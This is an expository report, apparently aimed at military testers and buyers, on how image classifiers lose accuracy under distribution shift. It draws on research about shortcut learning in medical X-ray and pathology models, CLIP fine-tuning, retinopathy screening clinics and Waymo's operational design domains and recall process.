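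To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on details unrelated to the right answer, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. These may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift can change many of them at once. For a simple linear classifier, they proved that the error can become very large when the model relies on many nuisance features and the shift tends to change them in ways that push the model toward the wrong answer. Collecting more data of the same quality can make this worse, because it adds more wrong labels to memorize. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the old distribution and lowered it on the new one.

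Noise in half the labels is extreme, and the reversal on FMoW needed several conditions at once. The usual positive relation returned with clean labels. It also returned, more weakly, when the researchers stopped training early or otherwise kept the models from memorizing all the noise. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common. Still, if a contractor's labels come from blurry images and are sure to include mistakes, a model that fits all of them is a bad sign.

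Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several other datasets where models with higher ordinary test scores tended to do worse after a shift. In such cases, a developer who picks the model with the best ordinary score will miss the best model for the new conditions. Similarly, the WILDS tumour detector got worse at the new hospital when researchers tuned it for the old ones.

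### Averages and shortcuts

The linear relation between accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data may hold for a whole test set but not for every part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the relation often results from averaging over very different images. Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted test data for subsets where the relation does not hold.

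A search like this could turn up odd subsets by chance or just collect the hardest images. The researchers found that the subsets were coherent in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, from MIT LIDS, reports that the researchers also separated out the examples models most often get wrong, to avoid confusing difficult images with the effect they were looking for.

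That effect comes from shortcuts, or spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not the object of interest. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, which may learn to label any animal on grass a cow. Similarly, if most of a developer's pictures of an enemy launcher come from one snowy test range, a model may learn to detect snow rather than the launcher.

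A shortcut raises the ordinary test score as long as the test images contain it too, so a model that relies on one can have high in-distribution accuracy and poor out-of-distribution accuracy. Benchmarks often show few such models. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* gives a reason: many popular benchmarks do not include shifts that make the shortcuts harmful. On this view, finding that the two accuracies rise together on a benchmark is weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless, because the benchmark may lack images where the shortcut fails, such as cows in a desert.

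Benchmarks built to test for shortcuts can rank the same training methods differently. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun compared published results for 22 training methods. The best method on Waterbirds, which shows birds against misleading backgrounds, was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They found similar differences in ranking in WILDS.

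Bell and colleagues propose three tests of such a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason should rank methods similarly. To apply the last test, they measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the shortcut:

*K* = log [ *P*(correct labels in the worst group, reweighted model) / *P*(correct labels in the worst group, ordinary model) ]

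The reweighted model is trained with extra weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. If it does much better than the ordinary model on the worst group, *K* is high and the shortcut is a large part of the problem. *K* was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which may explain why they gave different results. One of the benchmarks failed all three tests.

They recommend that developers calculate *K* for their own data and rely on the benchmark with the most similar value. A military developer would therefore have to suspect the right shortcut in advance and label it as well as the target, for instance by recording the background of every image.

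Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They tested 26 methods and found that those that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others. But they mostly created different shifts within the same few datasets, whereas Bell and colleagues compared different datasets, so both results may be right. Jeon and colleagues also found that combined shifts generally did more harm than single ones, except when one of them was a shortcut, because shortcuts did so much damage alone that adding another shift made almost no difference.

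### What pretraining has changed

Most of the recent progress on WILDS has come from starting with a foundation model. One such model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on images paired with captions. CLIP can be used zero-shot, meaning without further training, to classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Developers can also fine-tune it by continuing its training on labelled images for their own task.

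Fine-tuning can weaken the link between ordinary test scores and performance after a shift. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, May 2026) compared ways of fine-tuning ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy on that dataset from 68.3 to 81.3 percent, but average accuracy on four shifted versions of it fell slightly, from 59.5 to 59.1 percent.

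The likely reason is that fine-tuning overwrites much of what the model learned in pretraining. Morelli and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. After ordinary fine-tuning, only about a fifth of the original features remained in use. Their method, SAE-FT, penalizes the model for using new features, so that it mostly has to adjust the strength of the old ones. A model fine-tuned this way scored 82.9 percent on ImageNet and 64.6 percent on the shifted versions.

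They also tested two WILDS datasets:

| Method | iWildCam, familiar cameras (macro F1) | iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) | FMoW, earlier years (average accuracy) | FMoW, later years (worst region) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| Simple penalty on change | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

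Some of the 26-point difference between 69.2 and 42.8 in FMoW would probably exist without any change over time, because 69.2 is the average accuracy over all regions and 42.8 is the accuracy in the worst one.

The 2021 baselines were 32.3 in FMoW's worst region and 31.0 on new iWildCam cameras, so both scores have improved considerably. On FMoW, average accuracy on the earlier years also rose by about 10 points, so the newer models may be further up the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy after a shift. On iWildCam, most of the gain was on new cameras. Miller and colleagues had seen the same difference with ImageNet pretraining, which moved FMoW models along the existing line but put iWildCam models on a different one. They suggest that training on everyday photos helps a model handle many viewpoints, which is useful for a new wildlife camera but not for satellite images, which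 are all taken from directly overhead. If so, pretraining on web photos may help less with overhead surveillance than with a camera on a vehicle.

The exact method seems not to matter much. A simple penalty on changes to the model's internal representation tied with SAE-FT on FMoW. On new iWildCam cameras, SAE-FT beat the next-best method by one point, but its own scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points between training runs.

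Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 39.3 on new iWildCam cameras with the same version of CLIP, slightly above SAE-FT. But ordinary fine-tuning scored only 22.3 in that paper, against 35.6 in the tests by Morelli and colleagues. This 13-point gap, for nominally the same method, model and dataset, is much larger than SAE-FT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. A military buyer should ask every vendor to include a common baseline or, better, have one tester run all the models.

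Accuracy in the worst region of FMoW has improved little without broader pretraining. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet, already a common design in 2021. Their method trains a separate classifier for each past year and uses unlabelled new images to set each classifier's weight. It raised average accuracy from 46.7 to 50.2 percent, but accuracy in the worst region rose only from 30.7 to 31.5 percent.

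General-purpose models have not always done well on specialized images without fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and its best accuracy was 51.8 percent on iWildCam, 25.6 percent on FMoW and 58.1 percent on the tumour slides, where guessing would get about 50 percent. Another model's accuracy on one simple dataset varied by 37 points depending on the wording of the prompt.

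GPT-4o and CLIP are both old by late-2026 standards, and CLIP ViT-B/16 is also small. The largest current vision models may do much better, so these scores shouldn't be used to rule them out. A tester would need to run the specific model being offered.

### Test images the model may have seen before

If a developer trains a model from scratch, a tester can search the training data to check whether a region or sensor is new to the model. A foundation model's training data also include its pretraining data, which may be billions of images. Miller and colleagues still use "in-distribution" for the data of the particular task, but they point out that pretraining changes what the term means. OpenAI did not release the images it used to train CLIP, so outsiders can't fully check which domains are new to that model.

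*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the standard protocol for academic domain generalization benchmarks does not explicitly account for pretrained weights, so information about the test data can leak in and it is harder to tell what has improved. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that better benchmark results may come from stronger pretraining, with no improvement in the fine-tuning methods that researchers are trying to compare.

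FMoW's images have been public since the 2017 contest, so training data drawn from much of the web may include some of them, or other pictures of the same places. CLIP's low scores on FMoW before fine-tuning suggest that any such exposure did not help it much, but a newer and larger model might memorize more. Radar foundation models such as SARATR-X could have the same problem when they are tested on public radar images.

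If a model saw thousands of desert images in pretraining and will be used in a desert, its accuracy there is still real and useful. But if it saw the test images themselves, with their labels, its score may be too high even for new pictures of the same desert. A buyer can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

The Department of Defense's testing manual requires out-of-distribution examples in the withheld test set, but testers can't reliably identify them if the vendor keeps the pretraining data secret. The contract could require the vendor to disclose the data's sources and dates and to let the buyer search the data for copies of the test images. The testers should do the search themselves, because giving the vendor the test images would defeat the purpose of withholding them.

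If the vendor refuses, the safest test images are ones taken after the vendor delivered the model, since they can't be in its training data. They should include places and vehicles that rarely appear in public pictures, because the model may have trained on other photos of a famous airbase. Testers could also run a few older models with known training data on both the public images and the new ones. If the foundation model is far above the older models' line on the public images but close to it on the new ones, earlier exposure is a likely explanation. Testers would need new images after each update, in case the vendor has trained on the old ones.

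## Medical imaging models at hospitals they were not trained on

Hospitals are a good place to study shortcuts because they usually record which site, department and scanner produced an image. When a model does badly at a new site, researchers can use these records to check whether it had learned to recognize the disease or the hospital. The basic test is external validation, in which a finished model is run on data from a site that supplied none of its training data.

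### How a pneumonia model used the hospital as a cue

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a standard image network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images or on both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation.

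Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2 percent of those from NIH and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's written reports also counted a case as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

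The study scores models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
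| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues tested the model trained on images from both hospitals on a pooled set of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its AUC was 0.931, much higher than its score at either hospital alone. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and measures how often the model ranks the patient with pneumonia higher. In the pooled set, roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and roughly eight in ten of the other X-rays came from NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient puts most pairs in the right order. Zech and colleagues tried this rule, and it scored 0.861 without using anything in the X-rays.

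A rule that scores patients only by their hospital gives everyone at one hospital the same score, so it cannot tell which of them are sick. Testers can therefore remove much of the inflation in a model's measured accuracy by scoring it separately at each hospital. A military test set that combined pictures of a range full of launchers with pictures of farmland would inflate accuracy in the same way, and testers could correct much of it by scoring each location separately.

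The pooled model still did at least as well in Indiana as the models trained on data from a single hospital, so the shortcut seems to have inflated its test score more than it hurt its performance there.

The table also has enough numbers to separate the effect of harder data from the effect of the shift, as the WILDS comparisons do. The Mount Sinai model lost 0.085 when it moved to NIH. A model trained at NIH scored only 0.750 there, so 0.052 of the loss reflects harder images and 0.033 reflects the shift. In the other direction, the NIH model lost only 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but it scored 0.107 below the model trained there, so the shift had a larger effect despite the smaller drop. These figures are approximate because the Mount Sinai data contained about ten times as many pneumonia cases to learn from.

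### How the model could tell the hospitals apart

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital where each X-ray was taken. It was right for 99.95 percent of the NIH images, 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6 percent of the Indiana images.

One cue to the hospital was the small metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, because its style differed between hospitals. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent confidence. They suggest that differences in image processing or compression could leave traces across the whole image.

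The same thing happened within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, where a network distinguished portable X-rays taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error. The wards had a higher rate of pneumonia, 41.1 percent against 32.8 percent in the emergency department. The researchers found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

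Zech and colleagues tested whether a model that can identify the hospital uses that information to diagnose pneumonia. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on pooled test from both | AUC in Indiana |
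|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the pooled hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. As the rates moved apart, the pooled score rose above the Indiana score. This is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a cue, since the researchers deliberately changed only those rates. The evidence that the model also became worse in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and each AUC there is uncertain by nearly 0.1 in either direction.

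A military developer with images of targets and non-targets from two ranges could repeat the experiment fairly easily by varying the share of each range's images that show targets. If the test score rises as the difference between the two shares grows, the model is probably recognizing the range.

### COVID-19 models and the limits of external validation

Early in the pandemic, several groups published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Their training data had an extreme version of the pneumonia problem, because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another.

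DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a model that detects COVID-19 in X-rays. Their positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had collected from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. The model did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. A model trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset. Both classes of Spanish images came from the same region, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two classes were collected in different periods.

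DeGrave and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely cause.

To find out which features the model used, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. Such maps can be misleading, so the researchers also edited the images. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive patient and rose by an even larger factor for the negative patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the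 image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

Some shortcuts also work at a new hospital. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and a network could recognize the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both. Part of the accuracy the model kept on the Spanish data may therefore also have come from shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the model's performance reflected signs of the disease. Zech and colleagues give a similar example. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment, so a model may learn to find the tube. Such a model could pass external validation at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

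A detector of enemy vehicles could likewise pass tests on several ranges by using open ground as a cue, if the targets on every range are parked in the open. Testing on another range of the same kind would not expose this shortcut. The tester would need to edit the cue out of the images or place the target where the cue is absent.

How people assemble the data also matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each designed to respond to only one possible shortcut, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 cases from the rest, that shortcut is present in the data. The test found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It cannot rule out shortcuts it was not designed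 to detect.

Training methods offer little help when an image's source perfectly predicts its label. Many of them work by making a model ignore where an image came from. If all the launchers in a dataset come from one satellite and all the trucks from another, a model that ignores every difference between the two satellites' images must also ignore the difference between launchers and trucks. The developer needs at least some images of launchers and trucks from the same satellite.

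### How often accuracy falls, and by how much

Researchers have published thousands of medical imaging models but tested relatively few of them at another site. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, included 535 deep learning studies from 2015 to 2019 but compared internal with external results for only 77 of them. The studies were also small, with a median of 460 patients. Another review, *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, found that many studies relied on internal results alone, which may overstate accuracy.

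Where studies report external tests, the average drop in performance can be modest. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, a meta-analysis, combined results from 15 studies with internal tests and 8 with external ones.

| | Internal tests | External tests |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 89% | 83% |
| Specificity (share of healthy cases cleared) | 83% | 85% |

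The models missed 17 of every 100 cancers in the external tests, compared with 11 in the internal ones, although the difference in AUC looks small. Specificity was slightly higher in the external tests, so part of the loss in sensitivity may come from the threshold, the score developers choose as the point above which a model raises an alarm. A threshold that suits one hospital can be too strict at another, even if the model still ranks patients well. In the pneumonia study, scores that suited NIH were badly wrong for Mount Sinai, where the disease was much more common. A hospital can adjust a threshold with a moderate number of local cases, which takes much less work than retraining.

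The meta-analysis compares different groups of studies, so it doesn't measure how much any one model's performance dropped. Research teams that arrange an external test may have better models than teams that don't.

Some models show no measurable loss. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between internal and external results and found a clear drop in three. The other two were in Indiana, where there were too few cases to detect a moderate loss. They add that an external score can be higher than the internal one, for instance when the external images have cleaner labels or show more obvious disease.

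These results don't provide a reliable failure rate to apply to a new model, because the published tests cover a minority of models and the new hospitals were not a random sample.

### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

The X-ray studies used older networks, so they do not show whether models trained on much more data still recognize which hospital an image came from. The most thorough recent tests are in pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences contributed to the WILDS tumour detector's loss of accuracy at a new hospital. Pathologists now often use foundation models trained on very large numbers of tissue images. Such a model turns each small patch of tissue into an embedding, a list of numbers, and developers train a simple classifier on the embeddings.

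de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of these models. They took each patch, found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, and divided the number showing the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. The ratio was above 1 for only one model, Virchow2, at 1.2. For Phikon-v2 it was 0.74, and a simple classifier could name the hospital from that model's embeddings 99 percent of the time but the cancer type only 83 percent of the time.

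When Phikon-v2's embeddings led to the wrong cancer type, more than 95 percent of the closest misleading patches came from the patient's own hospital. The figure would have been 20 percent if hospital had made no difference.

In June 2026 BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, announced a larger benchmark called PathoROB, with tissue from 34 medical centres. All 20 foundation models tested had the problem, and classifiers could identify which hospital the tissue came from with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. In one case a classifier confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in training. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, as did models trained on images paired with text.

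PathoROB uses a different robustness index from the one in the earlier study:

index = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

*SO* counts similar patches that show the same kind of tissue but come from another hospital, and *OS* counts similar patches that show another kind of tissue but come from the same hospital. An index of 1 means that all the counted patches show the same kind of tissue and none come from the same hospital.

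The index leaves out any patch with neither *SO* nor *OS* patches among its nearest neighbours. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that the index used only 10 to 46 percent of the patches from the Camelyon slides, depending on the model. They instead measured, for every patch, whether its nearest *SO* neighbours (same tissue type, different hospital) were closer than its nearest *OS* neighbours (different tissue type, same hospital). The *OS* neighbours were closer for 13 percent of patches with Virchow2 and for 99 percent with the worst model, which means that the hospital affected those patches' positions more than the tissue type did.

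All 20 pathology models in that study encoded both the hospital and the presence of tumour very clearly, but they differed in which had more influence on the embedding. Grisi and colleagues also tested a model trained on ordinary photographs for comparison. Its typical patch had a better margin than the typical patch of 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was the worst at recognizing tumours. Specialist pretraining also made overconfidence worse in the satellite experiment with simulated cloud. A military buyer should not assume that a model pretrained on radar or aerial images will be less sensitive to a change of sensor.

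Hospital information in an embedding does harm only if a classifier uses it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in whole-slide diagnosis in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, using six foundation models and four cancer datasets. In an experiment similar to the one with pneumonia rates, they kept the number of training slides fixed and varied how closely diagnosis matched hospital, from no relation to the closest possible match. Diagnosis and hospital were always unrelated in the test slides. Accuracy fell as the match in the training slides became closer, although two models trained on images and text lost little accuracy on one breast cancer dataset.

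Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a common correction that removes differences between hospitals in the average and spread of each feature. It made results worse in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset, with an average loss of 0.6 points. It often improved results on one dataset and nearly always worsened them on another, so a developer cannot safely apply it without checking its effect.

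Fine-tuning the foundation model itself has worked better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes fine-tuning on images of the same tissue sample prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven machines. In each step, the model gets a patch with one combination of stain and scanner and has to find the same spot among 900 patches that all share another combination. It therefore can't tell the candidates apart by stain or scanner and has to use the tissue. The method needs no diagnoses and trains fewer than 5 percent as many parameters as the original model has.

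The fine-tuning raised the PathoROB index of seven models from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The researchers also used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep, so those scores are probably slightly inflated. The largest gains were on Camelyon, where the index uses the fewest patches. But average results on gene-expression prediction and slide diagnosis, which the researchers did not use to choose versions, also improved for every model. Calibration worsened for several models, so a buyer would still need to check the models' confidence figures.

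Earlier in 2026, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues reported a similar average gain across ten models, from 0.72 to 0.87, in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They had not published their method as of September. Gains were uneven, and on Camelyon an older model called Phikon rose from 0.01 to only 0.24.

The matched images are perhaps the most useful idea here for a military developer. Flying two sensors over the same vehicles on the same day produces pairs of images with the same content, and nobody has to label them. Such pairs can teach a model to ignore the difference between those sensors, but they provide no examples of a vehicle that neither sensor has recorded.

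### Image quality and clinic conditions in Thailand

A model can also do worse because the work around it has changed, which might be called workflow shift. Staff may take pictures in a hurry, send different patients for screening, or have no good way to act on the result. Tests on stored images can miss these changes completely.

Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, looks for signs of the disease in photographs of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test of the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The patients and cameras were therefore from the right country, but the test included only gradable images, meaning those clear enough for a diagnosis.

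Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then studied the system in eleven Thai clinics by observing and interviewing nurses. They found that clinic conditions affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. A nurse photographing a queue of patients in a bright room will get some poor images, and someone then has to decide what happens to those patients.

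Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, and a fifth of the photographs are too poor to grade. A model that finds 95 percent of cases in gradable images will find 76 of the 100. If the clinic also refers everyone with a poor image to a specialist, it catches 96, but it refers about 180 healthy people unnecessarily. The model's detection rate on gradable images is 95 percent either way.

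*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later test of the system in a working programme, which followed 7,651 patients in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. The programme referred 31.5 percent of patients, and an ungradable image was one ground for referral. Regional specialists also checked every image as a precaution. So the system could work well in real clinics, at least when the programme had a plan for bad images and enough specialists to catch mistakes.

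A military test on stored images can have the same gap if someone has discarded the blurred or partly hidden ones. Testers should record how many images the system or its operators reject, and count a target in a rejected image as missed unless someone else examines the image.

### Testing at each site, monitoring and planned changes

These results support testing a model at each new hospital before doctors rely on it. *OpenMidnight* (2026), which introduces an open pathology model, recommends independent validation in the intended setting, with separate checks of patient subgroups. A hospital can first run the model on its own recent cases without showing doctors the outputs, compare those outputs with confirmed diagnoses, and adjust the threshold if necessary. The hospital should measure the model's performance separately for each scanner and department, since the Mount Sinai wards and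 emergency department differed in both equipment and disease rates.

A model that performs well at first may become less accurate as the hospital replaces scanners and its mix of patients changes. Staff can monitor the images and the share of positive outputs without confirmed diagnoses, and should investigate a sudden change in either. But these measures can also change for other reasons, such as a flu season, and accuracy can change without affecting them. To measure accuracy, someone has to keep confirming the diagnosis for a sample of patients, including some the model cleared, so that the cases it missed are counted.

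Retraining is the obvious response when monitoring reveals a loss in performance, but it may introduce new faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these models as medical devices, and a manufacturer normally needs a new authorization for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

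Such a plan might cover retraining for a new scanner and set a minimum accuracy that the updated model must reach on a fixed set of cases. It works for changes that the manufacturer can foresee and test. A military contract could include a similar plan for new sensors or seasons. The contract should require a full retest after each update, even if the training settings stay the same.

All of these practices depend on confirmed diagnoses, which hospitals can often get from a laboratory test, a biopsy or the later course of an illness. Even so, the labels can differ between sites, as they did for pneumonia. An armed force, by contrast, may never learn whether an object that its model classified as a launcher was one.

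Researchers can also compare many hospitals. Zech and colleagues needed Indiana as an outside test for the model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data, and Indiana's 39 cases were barely enough. Finally, researchers need permission to compare the data. NIH and Indiana had made their images available to researchers, and Mount Sinai's ethics board approved the use of its records without asking each patient for consent. If several allied forces bought the same detector, each would have to agree to share its images, or at least its scores, before anyone could make the same comparison.

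## Automated driving in new cities, weather and rare situations

Developers of automated vehicles have handled distribution shift largely by controlling the conditions in which their cars drive. A driverless taxi company can choose its streets, hours and weather, and can stop service the same day if something goes wrong, whereas a hospital that buys a diagnostic model has to use it on whoever comes in. Automated vehicles have now driven far enough for researchers to measure their safety, but only in the conditions that the companies chose.

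### The operational design domain and new cities

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions in which a developer intends an automated vehicle to work, including place, weather, light and traffic. One ODD might be the surface streets of a mapped part of Phoenix, by day or night, except during floods. The vehicle should not start a trip outside its ODD, and should stop safely if conditions change during the trip so that they no longer fall within it.

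The standard scale of driving automation depends on this idea. A Level 4 car drives without human supervision, but only in certain areas or conditions. A Level 5 car would do so everywhere, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund.

An operational design domain (ODD) makes unfamiliar inputs rarer but doesn't improve the model's performance on them. It only helps with conditions that someone can name in advance and detect in time. For example, a company can keep its cars parked when snow is forecast, but it can't predict that an unusual accident will happen in front of one of them.

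Companies also enter new places in stages. They usually map the streets, drive them with a person at the wheel, and remove that person only when results are good enough, often in a small area first. This gives them local data before anyone depends on the system. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited operation in Austin in 2024.

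Local data matter because the crash record in some cities gives only a rough idea of what will happen in another. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) calculates how much an insurer could infer about a new city from Waymo's crashes in four others. The data cover 648 crashes, many of them minor, in about 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. The rate was 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin.

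The Austin figure is probably too high. Jang estimated each city's miles from its share of the cumulative total, which understates the miles in a city where the fleet is growing quickly, and Waymo's mileage in Austin roughly doubled in the first half of 2026. But Waymo's rate in San Francisco was more than twice its rate in Phoenix. Differences in traffic may explain much of that gap.

For cities with no record, Jang's model gave very wide 95 percent intervals: 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver, 0.14 to 8.3 for Boston and 0.045 to 11.3 for Miami. Each central estimate was around one crash per million miles, well below the rate in any of the four cities with records, so the widths of the intervals are more informative than the central estimates.

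Jang also tried to narrow the estimates by measuring how similar cities were in their roads, pedestrians and past crashes. With four cities, this predicted a held-out city no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. Simulations suggested that even if the similarity measure were right, it would take about twelve cities to detect its advantage reliably. Three or four ranges are likewise too few for a military tester to check whether a system's good results at one range predict good results in a new theatre that resembles it.

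### How a fleet finds and fixes a fault

Developers expect to miss some situations before launch, so they use the fleet to find them. The National Academies committee described the main parts of this feedback loop roughly as follows.

1. The cars record selected data. Some systems save the moments when the software and a human driver disagree, because storing and sorting everything would cost too much.
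2. Trained staff label what was in the scene.
3. Engineers look for the cause and recreate the scene in simulation, where they can vary the speed, the light or the position of other vehicles. They also simulate dangerous cases that the fleet has never recorded.
4. They retrain the model or change the code.
5. They test the new version on old cases as well as new ones, since a repair can break something else.
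6. They release it to the fleet gradually and keep watching.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the US. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the dates of one such loop at Waymo. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. As a side effect, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

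Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed its cars passing stopped buses more often, and traced the cause. A safety committee ordered a quick fix on 30 October, and after validation Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It then filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The police had issued 12 citations, and there had been no collisions.

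Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last update. That is quick for a car recall, and it was possible because Waymo owns every affected vehicle and can update it remotely. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, which comes to roughly 16 million miles over the eight weeks.

Austin's school district reported five more school bus incidents in November after the software update, though Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around the buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

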